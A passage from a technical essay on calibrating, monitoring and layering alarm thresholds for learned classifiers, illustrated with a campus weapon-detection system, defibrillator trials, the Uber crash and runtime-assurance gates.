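Radar engineers met this problem decades earlier. A radar compares each echo with a threshold, but rain, waves and hills also return echoes, and their strength varies from place to place. A fixed threshold would fill the screen with false targets in a storm. Constant-false-alarm-rate radar instead measures the background around each point and sets the threshold relative to it. H. M. Finn and R. S. Johnson published an early design in RCA Review (1968).

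The Neyman-Pearson approach in statistics is a general form of the same idea. It aims to catch as many threats as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. But the true rate is unknown and can only be estimated from a sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets and for each one chose the lowest threshold with at most 5% false alarms in the sample. Only about half of those thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Brom and Weigang found a similar weakness in accuracy guarantees. Thresholds that just met the target on a sample violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method with a statistical safety margin met it in all 190.

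Tong and colleagues add such a margin. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The engineers sort n harmless scores from lowest to highest and act only on scores above the k-th. The risk that the true rate exceeds α is then at most

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the probability that at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal threshold, in which case the k-th score is too low. The engineers use the smallest k that brings the sum down to δ.

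Even with the threshold at the highest harmless score, the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit α with probability (1 − α)^n, where n is the number of harmless inputs, so there is a minimum sample. For a 5% rate and a 5% risk, it is 59 harmless inputs. For the campus police threshold, it is 29,956, or thirty days of events. With so few events, the threshold would have to be the highest harmless score of the month, and the classifier would catch about 49% of attacks instead of 60%. With 640,000 events, the same guarantee leaves about 50 of them above the threshold instead of 64, and the classifier catches about 58% of attacks.

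The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores, as long as the engineers set the threshold with harmless inputs that they did not use to train the classifier. Those inputs must also be independent draws from the same population as future harmless inputs, so ten clips of one student with an umbrella do not count as ten draws. *VoteAlign* (2026), which applies the rule to a detector of maliciously altered images, likewise limits its guarantee to the population the calibration images came from.

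The 5% risk also applies separately to each update. If the university calibrated on new events every month, the chance that at least one of twelve thresholds exceeded the limit could reach 46%.

### How many harmless inputs a check needs

Berlin gives a rule for planning the size of a calibration set. If a threshold has a false-positive rate p, the 95% margin of error from n harmless inputs is about 2√(p/n) when p is small. Setting this equal to r × p, where r is the relative error that the operator can accept, gives

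n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

For the campus, with 1,000 harmless events a day, the rule gives:

| Action | Rate | Events to check it within 50% | Events to check it within 25% | Days of events for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 10% | 160 | 640 | Less than 1 |
| Alert a guard | 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 6.4 |
| Lock the doors | 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 64 |
| Call the police | 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 640 |

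For every row of the table, checking the false-alarm rate to within 25% requires about 64 harmless events above the threshold. Reaching that count takes less than a day at the logging threshold but 21 months at the police threshold. Calling the police, which does the most harm when it is a mistake, is therefore also the hardest response to verify.

Better curve fitting does not help much. With 50,000 harmless inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Berlin's correction changes the estimated rate by about 0.6%, whereas chance can move it by 28% in either direction.

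The engineers don't have to wait 21 months after each update, because they can run stored recordings through the new classifier. They also need less data to notice a large change. Among 100,000 stored events, the half-point shift would raise the number above the police threshold from about 10 to about 64. But a store of 640,000 events would include scenes from almost two years ago, perhaps recorded by cameras the university has since replaced. A shorter, more recent store would match today's campus better but give a less precise estimate of the rate.

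A company that supplied a hundred such campuses could collect 640,000 events in under a week. That would verify the average rate across its customers, but a university with a large drama department could still have a much higher rate. The supplier's figure is a reasonable starting point, and the university should check it against its own events at the levels where it has enough of them.

### What a fixed rate does not fix

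If attacks become ten times rarer and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.01%, the campus will make about 167 false calls for each correct one, instead of 17. The threshold may then no longer be justified, even though the university has kept the trigger fixed in the sense it intended.

It is better to hold the false-positive rate fixed than precision, and to have the university's security board reconsider that rate when the threat changes. Berlin argues against fixing precision because attacks are few and attackers keep changing their methods, so any estimate of precision rests on a small and unreliable count. A worse problem is that, to keep precision constant, the system would have to lower its threshold whenever attacks became more common, or whenever somebody believed they had. The campus would then call the police on weaker evidence after every scare.

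A fixed false-alarm rate also doesn't show how many attacks the classifier detects. If a bad update left the classifier scoring events at random, Berlin's method would still set its false-alarm rate to 0.01%. The campus would then call the police for one in 10,000 harmless events and only one in 10,000 attacks. Berlin leaves detection to a separate comparison of the old and new classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. In the card payment test, the classifier caught 83% of fraud at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

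The campus can't make that comparison from its own history. It has about ten attacks in 1,000 days, and if the classifier caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate would run from 26% to 88%. The engineers would need staged attacks or footage from elsewhere, which may not resemble the next real attack.

The threshold also depends on the calibration set. Records that list false alarms as attacks push it down, as the hospital simulations showed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, examine the opposite mistake, in which a few real threats remain among the supposedly harmless inputs. Threats usually score high, so they push the threshold up. False alarms then become rarer than intended, and the classifier misses more threats. Radar has the same weakness, because a second aircraft near the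 first can raise the measured background and hide the first.

Deleting the highest-scoring inputs removes harmless ones along with the threats, and Bashari and colleagues found that this can raise false alarms above the target. They recommend having people check a limited number of the highest-scoring inputs, for example 50, and delete only confirmed threats. This would take the campus an afternoon. Among 100,000 stored events, the top 50 would include all of those above the police threshold.

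### Watching the rate between updates

Even a perfect calibration set contains only past data. Cisco says that calibration doesn't replace monitoring for drift, so the university also needs to monitor its false police calls between updates. Below, a "warning" means the monitor's message to the engineers, not an alarm from the classifier.

A statistical test's stated error rate holds only if the engineers run the test once. If they run it every week until something looks wrong, they will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with a standard method that should have been wrong 10% of the time. When they repeated the calculation as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%.

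Their own test allows continuous checking. It computes an upper limit on the error rate before deployment and a lower limit on the rate since then, and warns when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than an agreed tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false warning stays below a chosen figure, such as 5%.

The test also gives no warning about changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and found that only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently hurt the classifier's performance, although this looked like the mildest change to a person. A monitor that reacted to any unusual input would have warned about the other distortions too.

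Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a related test that works like a series of bets against the claim that the rate is acceptable. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each harmless event by

1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is 1 if the event led to a police call and 0 otherwise, ε is the accepted false-positive rate, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is no higher than ε, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

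On the campus, ε is 0.0001. With λ at 5.4, each false call multiplies the stake by 6.4, and each day without one multiplies it by about 0.58. Three false calls in four days would bring the stake to about 30 and trigger a warning. If the half-point update arrived on the day the monitor started, the warning would come after about six days on average.

But if the update arrived after a hundred normal days, the stake would have shrunk almost to nothing and would need about two months to recover. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by working with the logarithm of the stake and never letting it fall below zero:

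today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + 1.86 × today's false calls − 0.54)

The chart gives a warning when the sum crosses a control limit. With a limit of 6.9, false warnings come at least 1,000 days apart on average, and the half-point shift takes about twelve days to detect. A higher limit would mean fewer false warnings and a longer delay.

Small changes take much longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a similar method, the expected delay grows as the harmful change gets smaller.

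These methods all require correct labels. The campus can get them for police calls by having an investigator review each one, but many operators would rather monitor only the inputs, which requires no labeling. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) warn in *MLDemon* that such monitors can miss a collapse in accuracy when the inputs look the same as before. Their system asks experts to label a batch of inputs at regular intervals, and it lengthens the intervals only after changes in the inputs have proved to track changes in accuracy well.

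The choice of what to monitor also affects how long a problem goes undetected. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that AUROC is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a problem. An average over all patients can also mislead when the response changes the outcome, as treatment does in a hospital. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a CUSUM chart for models that keep learning while doctors act on their predictions. The chart uses only patients who received standard care and compares predictions with outcomes among patients at the same predicted risk. This works if doctors choose treatments by predicted risk alone, or if any other bias in their choices stays constant.

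### Retraining or resetting the threshold

After a warning, the engineers can retrain the classifier, or keep it and choose a new threshold. Brom and Weigang compared the two options on streams of 9,000 questions with a change partway through. A person took over whenever the model's confidence fell below its threshold, and the target was again at least 95% accuracy on the questions the model answered alone.

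They built an automatic loop that checked a random 5% of those answers. If the checks made it very likely that accuracy had fallen below 95%, the loop retrained the model, and it could also choose a new threshold. They compared it with retraining after every 3,000 questions and with choosing a new threshold after every 500 without ever retraining. The table gives the share of 500-question blocks after the change in which accuracy was below 95%:

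| Response | New topics appeared | Some labels swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic loop | 86% | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 questions | 83% | 62% |
| New threshold every 500 questions | 37% | 21% |

The loop reacted late because it had only about 25 checked answers per block. It typically first retrained 1,924 questions after the new topics appeared. It did better with a switch from Portuguese to English, which hardly affected the model. Its guarantee held, and it didn't retrain unnecessarily.

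Brom and Weigang preregistered the claim that the loop would cost less than the best alternative, but the results did not support it. The good result for resetting the threshold is weaker evidence because they made that comparison only after seeing the data. Resetting the threshold also required 302 to 572 human labels per 1,000 questions, compared with 110 to 133 for the loop. Even the best method failed in more than a third of the blocks after new topics appeared.

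Accuracy among accepted answers is closer to precision than to a false-positive rate, so these figures don't transfer directly to police calls, but the order of resetting the threshold first and retraining second probably does. The engineers can reset the threshold the same day, using only harmless events. Retraining takes longer and changes the scores again, so they would have to reset the threshold afterwards anyway.

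Timans and colleagues suggest monitoring many candidate thresholds at once to tell when a new threshold is not enough. If all of them fail, the model needs an update. For a false-positive rate, though, some threshold always passes, because the threshold can be set so high that the system never calls the police. The university should therefore retrain when every threshold that keeps the rate at 0.01% misses too many attacks.

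### Using the log as an early warning

The campus can discover most shifts from the log, without waiting for false police calls. After the half-point update, log entries rise from 100 to 217 a day. Chance alone seldom moves the daily count by more than 20, so the campus can see the problem on the first day. Establishing that false police calls have risen takes about a week.

This check needs no labels. Only one event in 100,000 is a real threat, so almost every log entry is a false alarm, and the total is a good enough estimate of how many there are. For malware classifiers, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* likewise recommends monitoring how often a threshold produces an alert, as well as AUROC.

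The log's advantage over police calls is greatest for small shifts. An update that raised every score by about 0.095 would increase false police calls by 45% and log entries from 100 to about 118 a day. One day's count might not stand out, but a week's total would be about 824 instead of 700, far more than chance would normally produce. The engineers could therefore detect the shift from a week of log entries, while detecting it from police calls would take nearly a year. Because campuses have busy and quiet weeks, the engineers should compare term time with term time, or run the same stored events through the old and new versions of the classifier.

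The log gives early warning only if the mild and severe levels rise and fall together. During the drama festival, ten events a day involve a stage weapon. Even if the system logged all ten, the daily total would rise only from 100 to about 109, while false police calls rose sixfold. The problem might show up in the guard alerts, since ten more a day would double them.

A change confined to the highest scores would not show up in the counts of milder responses. Suppose that, after retraining on umbrella clips labelled as attacks, the classifier moves 5 in every 10,000 harmless events from just below the police threshold to just above it. Those events already triggered a log entry, a guard alert and a locked door, so those three counts stay the same, but the campus now makes six false police calls every ten days instead of one.

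To catch such a change before release, the engineers could keep a collection of harmless events that look alarming, such as clips of umbrellas, tripods and stage weapons. They would run the clips through the old and new classifiers and count how many reach the police threshold with each. They couldn't use the collection to measure the false-positive rate, because it contains a much larger share of alarming clips than ordinary events do. But a few hundred clips could show that the highest scores have moved, which would otherwise take many thousands of ordinary events.

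## Designing a graduated response

Even a good monitor can take days to detect that a threshold has shifted, and the system keeps acting in the meantime. A graduated response can limit the harm during that time. It is a series of increasingly severe actions, each with its own trigger. In the campus system, the actions are a log entry, a guard alert, locked doors and a police call.

A single threshold with a warning attached provides no milder response to weaker evidence, though it can look like a graduated response. If the campus had only the police threshold, and a loudspeaker announced each call as the system made it, the same evidence would trigger both the announcement and the call.

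*Closing the Loop* (Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2026) describes a system that uses a learned detector to protect a network from hijacked devices, such as sensors and printers. When the detector raises an alert, the system disconnects the device and revokes its login certificate, which together take less than half a second. Revocation is much harder to undo, because it keeps the device out until an operator reinstates it, whereas a device that was only disconnected could normally log straight back in. A graduated version could disconnect the device first and revoke the certificate only if the unusual traffic resumed after the device logged back in.

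### Ranking the actions

The order of the levels depends on how much harm a mistaken action does and how long that harm takes to undo. On the campus, a guard can unlock a door in seconds, but nobody can undo what happens when armed officers confront a student. The order may differ in a hospital, where locking the doors could delay an emergency patient and do more harm than a mistaken police call.

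A mild level should also either reduce the harm if the threat is real or produce better evidence, because otherwise it only adds delay. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for supervising robots in service, lists closer monitoring, a narrower range of tasks and more human oversight as low-burden responses to use before harder ones.

Each response level needs its own false-alarm budget, which is the share of harmless events allowed to lead to that action. Berlin's conversion can keep every threshold at its intended false-alarm rate after an update, but the budget has to cover the complete trigger, including any waiting time.

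### One event, second by second

Until now, each campus event has had a single score. Suppose that the classifier scores the camera image once a second and that the event's score is the highest of these. A student comes in from the rain and takes a long umbrella out of a bag. The table gives the most severe action each score permits, before and after the update that adds 0.5:

| Second | Scene | Score before | Action permitted | Score after | Action permitted |
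|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student walks in | 0.9 | None | 1.4 | Log |
| 2 | Long, dark object leaves the bag | 2.5 | Guard | 3.0 | Guard |
| 3 | Student holds it level | 3.3 | Doors | 3.8 | Police |
| 4 | Somebody walks past the camera | 3.0 | Guard | 3.5 | Doors |
| 5 | Student still holds it level | 3.5 | Doors | 4.0 | Police |
| 6 | Student still holds it level | 3.4 | Doors | 3.9 | Police |
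| 7 | Umbrella starts to open | 2.0 | Log | 2.5 | Guard |
| 8 | Umbrella is open | 0.8 | None | 1.3 | Log |

Before the update, the system locks the doors but never calls the police. After the update, it calls them at second 3 if there is no waiting time. If the trigger instead requires five scores in a row at or above 3.72, the updated system makes no call, because the longest such run is two, and the umbrella is open by second 8.

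The waiting time would not have prevented the police call if the student had held the umbrella level for ten seconds. The updated classifier would have given five high scores in a row, and the call would have come four seconds later than without the wait.

Suppose the wait stops four out of five false calls. The original false-positive rate for police calls then falls from 0.01% to 0.002%, or one false call every fifty days. If the wait still stops four out of five after the half-point shift, the rate rises to about 0.013%, or one false call every eight days. That is close to the rate the university accepted before it added the wait, so the wait offsets most of the shift's effect. But the rate has grown 6.4-fold, and the growth could be larger, because raising every score also keeps events above the threshold for longer.

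The university might prefer to use this margin to catch more attacks. With the wait in place, it could lower the police threshold to 3.29 and still have a false-positive rate of 0.01%. About 75% of attacks would reach the threshold, up from 60%, though some might not stay above it for five seconds. But the wait would then no longer provide a margin against a bad update.

### Repeated frames from one camera

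If each score had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false alarm, five in a row would occur by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts. The real chance is vastly higher because repeated frames from one camera are not independent evidence. They show the same umbrella from the same angle in the same light, and the same classifier scores them all. The correct calculation is

P(five high scores) = P(first is high) × P(next four are high, given that the first is)

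In the campus example, the second factor is one in five. Waiting removes brief errors, such as those caused by a reflection or a blurred frame, but not mistakes that last as long as the object is in view.

The overlap can also come from how the scores are calculated. Korkmaz and colleagues' system acts after three anomalous scores in a row. It calculates a score every minute from the last four minutes of traffic, so each score shares three minutes of data with the one before. A single minute of odd but harmless traffic therefore affects four successive scores, which could be enough to evict a device. The engineers would have to count how often harmless traffic produces three anomalous scores in a row, because cubing the false-positive rate of one score would give far too low a figure.

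### Choosing the waiting time

A longer wait prevents more false alarms but delays every correct one. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) manages this trade-off with a counter that rises by one at each positive reading and returns to zero at a negative one. If the trigger requires k consecutive positive readings taken Δ seconds apart, it delays the alarm by at least (k − 1) × Δ seconds, which is four seconds on the campus.

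If the counter returns to zero after any low score, one bad frame restarts the wait. Requiring four high scores out of five would allow for one bad frame, such as when somebody walks past the camera. Many heart defibrillators count this way, for example by requiring 30 fast heartbeats out of 40.

Very strong evidence may justify skipping the wait. *ARC-2* normally requires three signs of trouble at once, but it has a separate path for a single catastrophic failure, such as a robot losing the ability to recognise people. It warns that requiring all three signs in every case "maximizes dangerous false negatives".

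On the campus, an event that scored 5 or more could trigger an immediate police call. About 15% of attacks would score that high, and this route would produce a false call about once every nine and a half years. But this trigger is the most sensitive to a shift in scores. Adding 0.5 to every score would multiply its false-positive rate by 12, compared with 6.4 at the ordinary police threshold. A fast route therefore needs its own false-positive budget and its own check after every update.

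### Moving down and expiring

In the original umbrella event, the score goes from 3.3 to 3.0 and back up to 3.5 within three seconds. If the doors locked and unlocked at the same threshold of 3.09, they would lock, unlock and lock again. If they unlocked only below 2.6, the gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, would keep them locked from second 3 until second 7.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) uses different thresholds for entering and leaving an alert level, based on a score that falls as an AI agent becomes less reliable. The agent moves from "Safe" to "Watch" when its score drops to 85 but returns to "Safe" only when the score climbs back to 88. Below 50, the system stops the agent, and only a person can restart it. The three-point gap prevents repeated switching between "Safe" and "Watch" only if the score normally varies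 by less than three points.

The gap can also be measured in time. Korkmaz and colleagues' alert ends only after five normal scores and at least 180 seconds. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) instead makes alerts quicker to close than to open, requiring three high readings to open one and two low readings to close it. The shorter closing time makes an alert more likely to end during a brief lull, although the paper justifies it as protection against that mistake.

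An update also shifts the lower threshold. A scene that used to score 2.2 now scores 2.7, which is enough to keep the doors locked. Engineers would not see this in the false-positive rate, which counts how many events lock the doors but not how long the doors stay locked. They therefore need to recalibrate both thresholds and record how long each lockdown lasts.

Even with a lower threshold, a level can get stuck if, for example, a film poster in view of a camera keeps the score high all day. An expiry ends the level after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, unless a guard renews it. The system then returns to its mildest level and needs new evidence for each step up. The system should notify the guard shortly before the doors unlock, since an attacker could otherwise wait for the expiry. A police call can't expire, although the university can phone to cancel it.

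Expiry dates are also useful for changes to the thresholds. If the security board lowers the police threshold after a nearby attack, it can set a date on which the old threshold returns. Otherwise an emergency measure can become permanent because nobody reconsiders it.

### The defibrillator trials

The strongest experimental evidence on delaying a severe response or raising its threshold comes from implanted defibrillators. These devices monitor the heart and treat dangerously fast rhythms with rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock. A treatment is inappropriate if the patient's rhythm was not one the device is meant to treat.

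In the MADIT-RIT trial (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012), doctors randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings. The patients were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm and received the implant as a precaution.

| Setting | Wait before treatment, by heart rate in beats per minute | Risk of a first inappropriate treatment | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds at 170–199, 1 second from 200 | Baseline | Baseline |
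| Higher threshold | No treatment below 200, 2.5 seconds from 200 | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Longer delay | 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, 2.5 seconds from 250 | 76% lower | 44% lower, not statistically significant |

The longer-delay setting was itself graduated, because the device waited less when the heart beat faster. It prevented almost as many inappropriate treatments as the higher threshold, but the evidence that it saved lives was weaker.

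In *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) examined why fewer patients died. Over an average of 1.4 years, 71 patients died. Patients who received an inappropriate treatment had 2.6 times the risk of death, and those who received an appropriate shock had 6.3 times the risk. Sicker hearts also trigger more treatments, so these figures do not establish that the treatments caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) raised the possibility that pacing did harm and called the results "hypothesis generating". Ruwald and colleagues found no sign of added risk among patients who received only appropriate pacing, but with so few deaths they could not rule it out.

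A later trial tested a longer delay alone. Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that required either 30 fast heartbeats out of 40 or the standard 18 out of 24. The longer requirement reduced treatments overall by 37% and first inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years. Death rates were similar, at 5.5 per 100 patient-years with the longer requirement and 6.3 with the standard one. Fainting caused by a dangerous rhythm was more common with the longer requirement, at 3.1 against 1.9 per 100 patient-years. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial could not rule out a threefold increase.

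*Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) combined these two trials with two other randomized trials and found 26% fewer deaths with the more restrictive settings. It found no significant difference in fainting.

Waiting works partly because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. In another trial, reviewed in *State of the art of ICD programming*, 34% of fast episodes in one group ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds the device needed to charge. In *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) conclude from the trials that many such rhythms are not immediately fatal and do not need an instant shock.

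### Patients whose devices waited too long

The restrictive settings have also led to deaths. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes ten patients whose working defibrillators did not promptly treat ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Five of the patients died. In nine of the ten, the rhythm did not meet the device's criteria for treatment. Seven of those nine devices had thresholds that followed general recommendations but that no published trial had tested on that manufacturer's models. The high thresholds interacted with other features, such as strict rules for when an episode had ended.

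Such failures are easy to miss. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* reports that staff at Barts Heart Centre in London reviewed 849 patients with restrictive settings in 2020 and found no untreated dangerous rhythms. They later identified six patients from the wider clinic who had died without the shocks they needed, but only because someone happened to download the devices' records after death. Doctors rarely check a defibrillator after a patient dies, but patients usually report a mistaken shock.

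These cases show that waiting can kill, but not whether it kills more people than it saves. The randomized trials are better evidence on that question because they counted every death, including any that followed a missed rhythm. In an editorial that Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty even though devices would then miss some important rhythms.

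One safeguard is to shorten the wait when there are signs that the detector is missing something. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes defibrillators that check the heart's signal through a second channel. If that signal becomes too weak or disappears, the device lowers its heart-rate threshold and requires only six fast beats. In the reported case, the first shock came 24 seconds after fibrillation began.

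A proven setting helps only if somebody installs it. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues checked 1,815 implantable defibrillators in a European monitoring database and found that 68.7% lacked the restrictive settings that the trials support (*Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*). An operator should therefore read the thresholds and waiting times from the running system instead of relying on the approved policy.

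### What the trials mean for learned classifiers

The defibrillators in these trials followed fixed rules, and a heart rate of 200 means the same thing after a software update. Because an update may change what a classifier's score of 3.72 means, the trials do not show how well a higher threshold or a longer wait protects against shifting scores.

The threats also differ in how likely they are to stop on their own. A fast heart rhythm may do so, so the device can sometimes avoid treatment even when it has detected a real problem. An armed attacker is much less likely to stop within five seconds, and one who knows about the wait could keep restarting it by hiding the weapon every four seconds.

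The trials show that a system built to save lives is not always safest when it acts as early as possible. They also show that researchers can test delay fairly by assigning it at random and counting all the harm with and without it. The campus has too few attacks for such a trial. It can measure how many false calls a wait prevents, but it has to estimate the harm caused by delay from staged exercises.

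### Time lost when the threat is real

A one-second delay can matter a great deal in a car. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, documented a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause dangerous manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over.

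The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second while the car travelled about 19 metres. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown.

The wait was only one of several causes. Uber had also capped automatic braking, and the system would not brake hard if that could only soften a collision, so it probably would not have braked hard even without the wait. The system had also lost time earlier as it switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her past positions, so it could not predict her path. A campus counter would have the same weakness if it restarted whenever the classifier's label changed from "rifle" to "pole", so it should count high threat scores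 whatever the label.

Nobody used the one-second wait either. The system did not alert the operator when the wait began, and she had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down. The campus can use the delay before the police trigger to lock the doors and have a guard look at the camera.

The cost rule also applies to the wait. If a four-second wait stops 80 of the campus's 100 false police calls over 1,000 days and delays its six correct ones, it is worthwhile as long as each delay does less harm than about 13 false calls. Officers take minutes to arrive, so four seconds will often matter little, but the harm is far greater if the wait causes the system to miss an attack altogether.

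### When a mild level leads automatically to a severe one

A mild response can lead to a more severe one just because time runs out. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that watches over older people. If it detects possible danger, it escalates after 20, 40 or 60 seconds without a response, depending on how serious the evidence is. New evidence can shorten the deadline but never extend it, and the deadline stands even if the original evidence expires. An "okay" from the person ends the episode.

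Escalating an unanswered alert is reasonable for someone who may have fallen and be unable to speak, because silence is a sign of danger. On the campus, silence usually means a guard is busy. Suppose every guard alert turned into a police call unless a guard cancelled it within a minute, and guards failed to answer 5% of their ten false alerts a day. That would add a false police call every two days and raise the false-positive rate for police calls from 0.01% to about 0.06%. The half-point shift has almost the same effect. An unanswered alert should go to another guard, and the police trigger should still require its own evidence.

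A mild action can also create evidence for a harsher one. Students who find the doors locked may run or shout, and the classifier may then give them higher scores. The university could test for this by running lockdown drills and checking whether the scores rise after the doors lock. If they do, the police trigger should not count running or shouting that begins after the lockdown.

### Alerts that staff stop reading

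The guard threshold catches 95% of attacks, but attacks are so rare that only about one alert in a thousand is real. Axelsson expected people to ignore alarms even when a far larger share were real, and the University of Michigan's hospitals paused their sepsis alerts after nurses complained of getting too many. If guards stop looking, this response level does little except record that somebody was notified.

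A graduated response cannot fully overcome this objection, because its mild levels use low thresholds on purpose. The university could raise the guard threshold to 3.09, the level at which the doors lock. Guards would then get one alert a day instead of ten, and about one in 120 would be real, but only 81% of attacks would reach them. The university could also send recorded clips of staged attacks through the system at unannounced times and measure how many the guards open within a minute. If they open only half, the university should assume the guard level will stop at most half of the attacks that reach it.

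## Authorizing severe actions separately from detection

The campus's thresholds and waiting times all depend on one classifier's score, so an update that raises the score loosens all of them at once. Separate authorization requires that something other than the learned classifier also permit a severe action, so the classifier still detects threats but can no longer call the police by itself.

### Three kinds of authorizer

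The university could use a fixed rule, a second detector or a person to authorize severe actions. A fixed rule is a short piece of ordinary software that checks a proposed action against known facts. For example, it could block an automatic police call from the theatre during a rehearsal that the drama department has registered. The second detector could be a metal detector built into the doorway, and the person could be a guard watching live video.

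None of these helps much without evidence from a source other than the classifier. Suppose a rule permits a police call only if the score is at least 4. About 0.003% of harmless events reach that score before the half-point update and 0.023% after it, so the rule lets through about seven times as many false calls even though it still runs as written. A rule about the object's length has the same weakness if the classifier's image processing estimates the length. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that errors in perception carry over into the descriptions of objects that such rules use. The false speeds that made Tesla's cars brake would have satisfied a rule that allowed braking only for an approaching vehicle.

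A human reviewer can also lack independent evidence. By the officers' account of Lavender, the 20-second check mainly confirmed that the target was a man, which is almost no evidence that he was a militant. A guard who sees one blurred frame labelled "armed person, 0.97" similarly has little to go on beyond the classifier's label.

A cap on the number of actions is an exception, because it limits the harm without requiring any evidence about the event. If the campus allowed one automatic police call a week and required a guard's approval for any more, the half-point update could cause at most 52 automatic false calls a year instead of about 235. But an attacker could use up the week's automatic call by waving an umbrella on Monday, and a call about a real threat later that week would then have to wait for a guard's approval.

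### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and robots call this kind of protection runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A primary controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. A separate mechanism checks the proposal and either lets it through or substitutes a safe one. In the Simplex architecture, a simple backup controller takes over when the primary controller's command would be dangerous. Other designs change the command only as much as safety requires.

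The mechanism checks whether the system could still stay safe after the proposed action. It doesn't have to determine whether the action is the best one, which is often impossible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time, so the mechanism has to step in earlier, while the backup controller can still brake.

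On the campus, a guard can undo a lockdown but not an armed confrontation, so the check has to come before the police call.

This arrangement suits a classifier that keeps changing. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the safety check does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers can change that controller without verifying the check again. Engineers normally also have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system is running. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

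### A guarantee that survives retraining

The university would like to retrain its classifier every month without reopening the question of whether police calls are safe. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when a check of this kind, which they call a gate, allows that. The gate must certify the whole set of permitted actions at once, and the learned part must have no way around it. There must also be a backup that engineers have shown to be safe. Under these conditions,

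P(any safety violation) ≤ Σ P(the gate's permitted set contains an unsafe action) + η

The sum runs over all the decisions the gate makes, and η is the remaining risk that the backup or the rest of the design fails. The formula doesn't depend on the learned classifier, so the limit still holds if engineers retrain or replace the classifier halfway through a run, or even if an attacker controls it. A bad classifier only makes the gate refuse more often.

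Certifying the whole set matters because many systems try again after a refusal. Suppose a gate checks proposals one at a time and wrongly permits 5% of the unsafe ones. The learned part submits ten unsafe proposals and carries out the first one that the gate permits. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. With fifty proposals it is 92%. If the gate makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, where no two errors ever coincide, ten proposals bring it to 50%.

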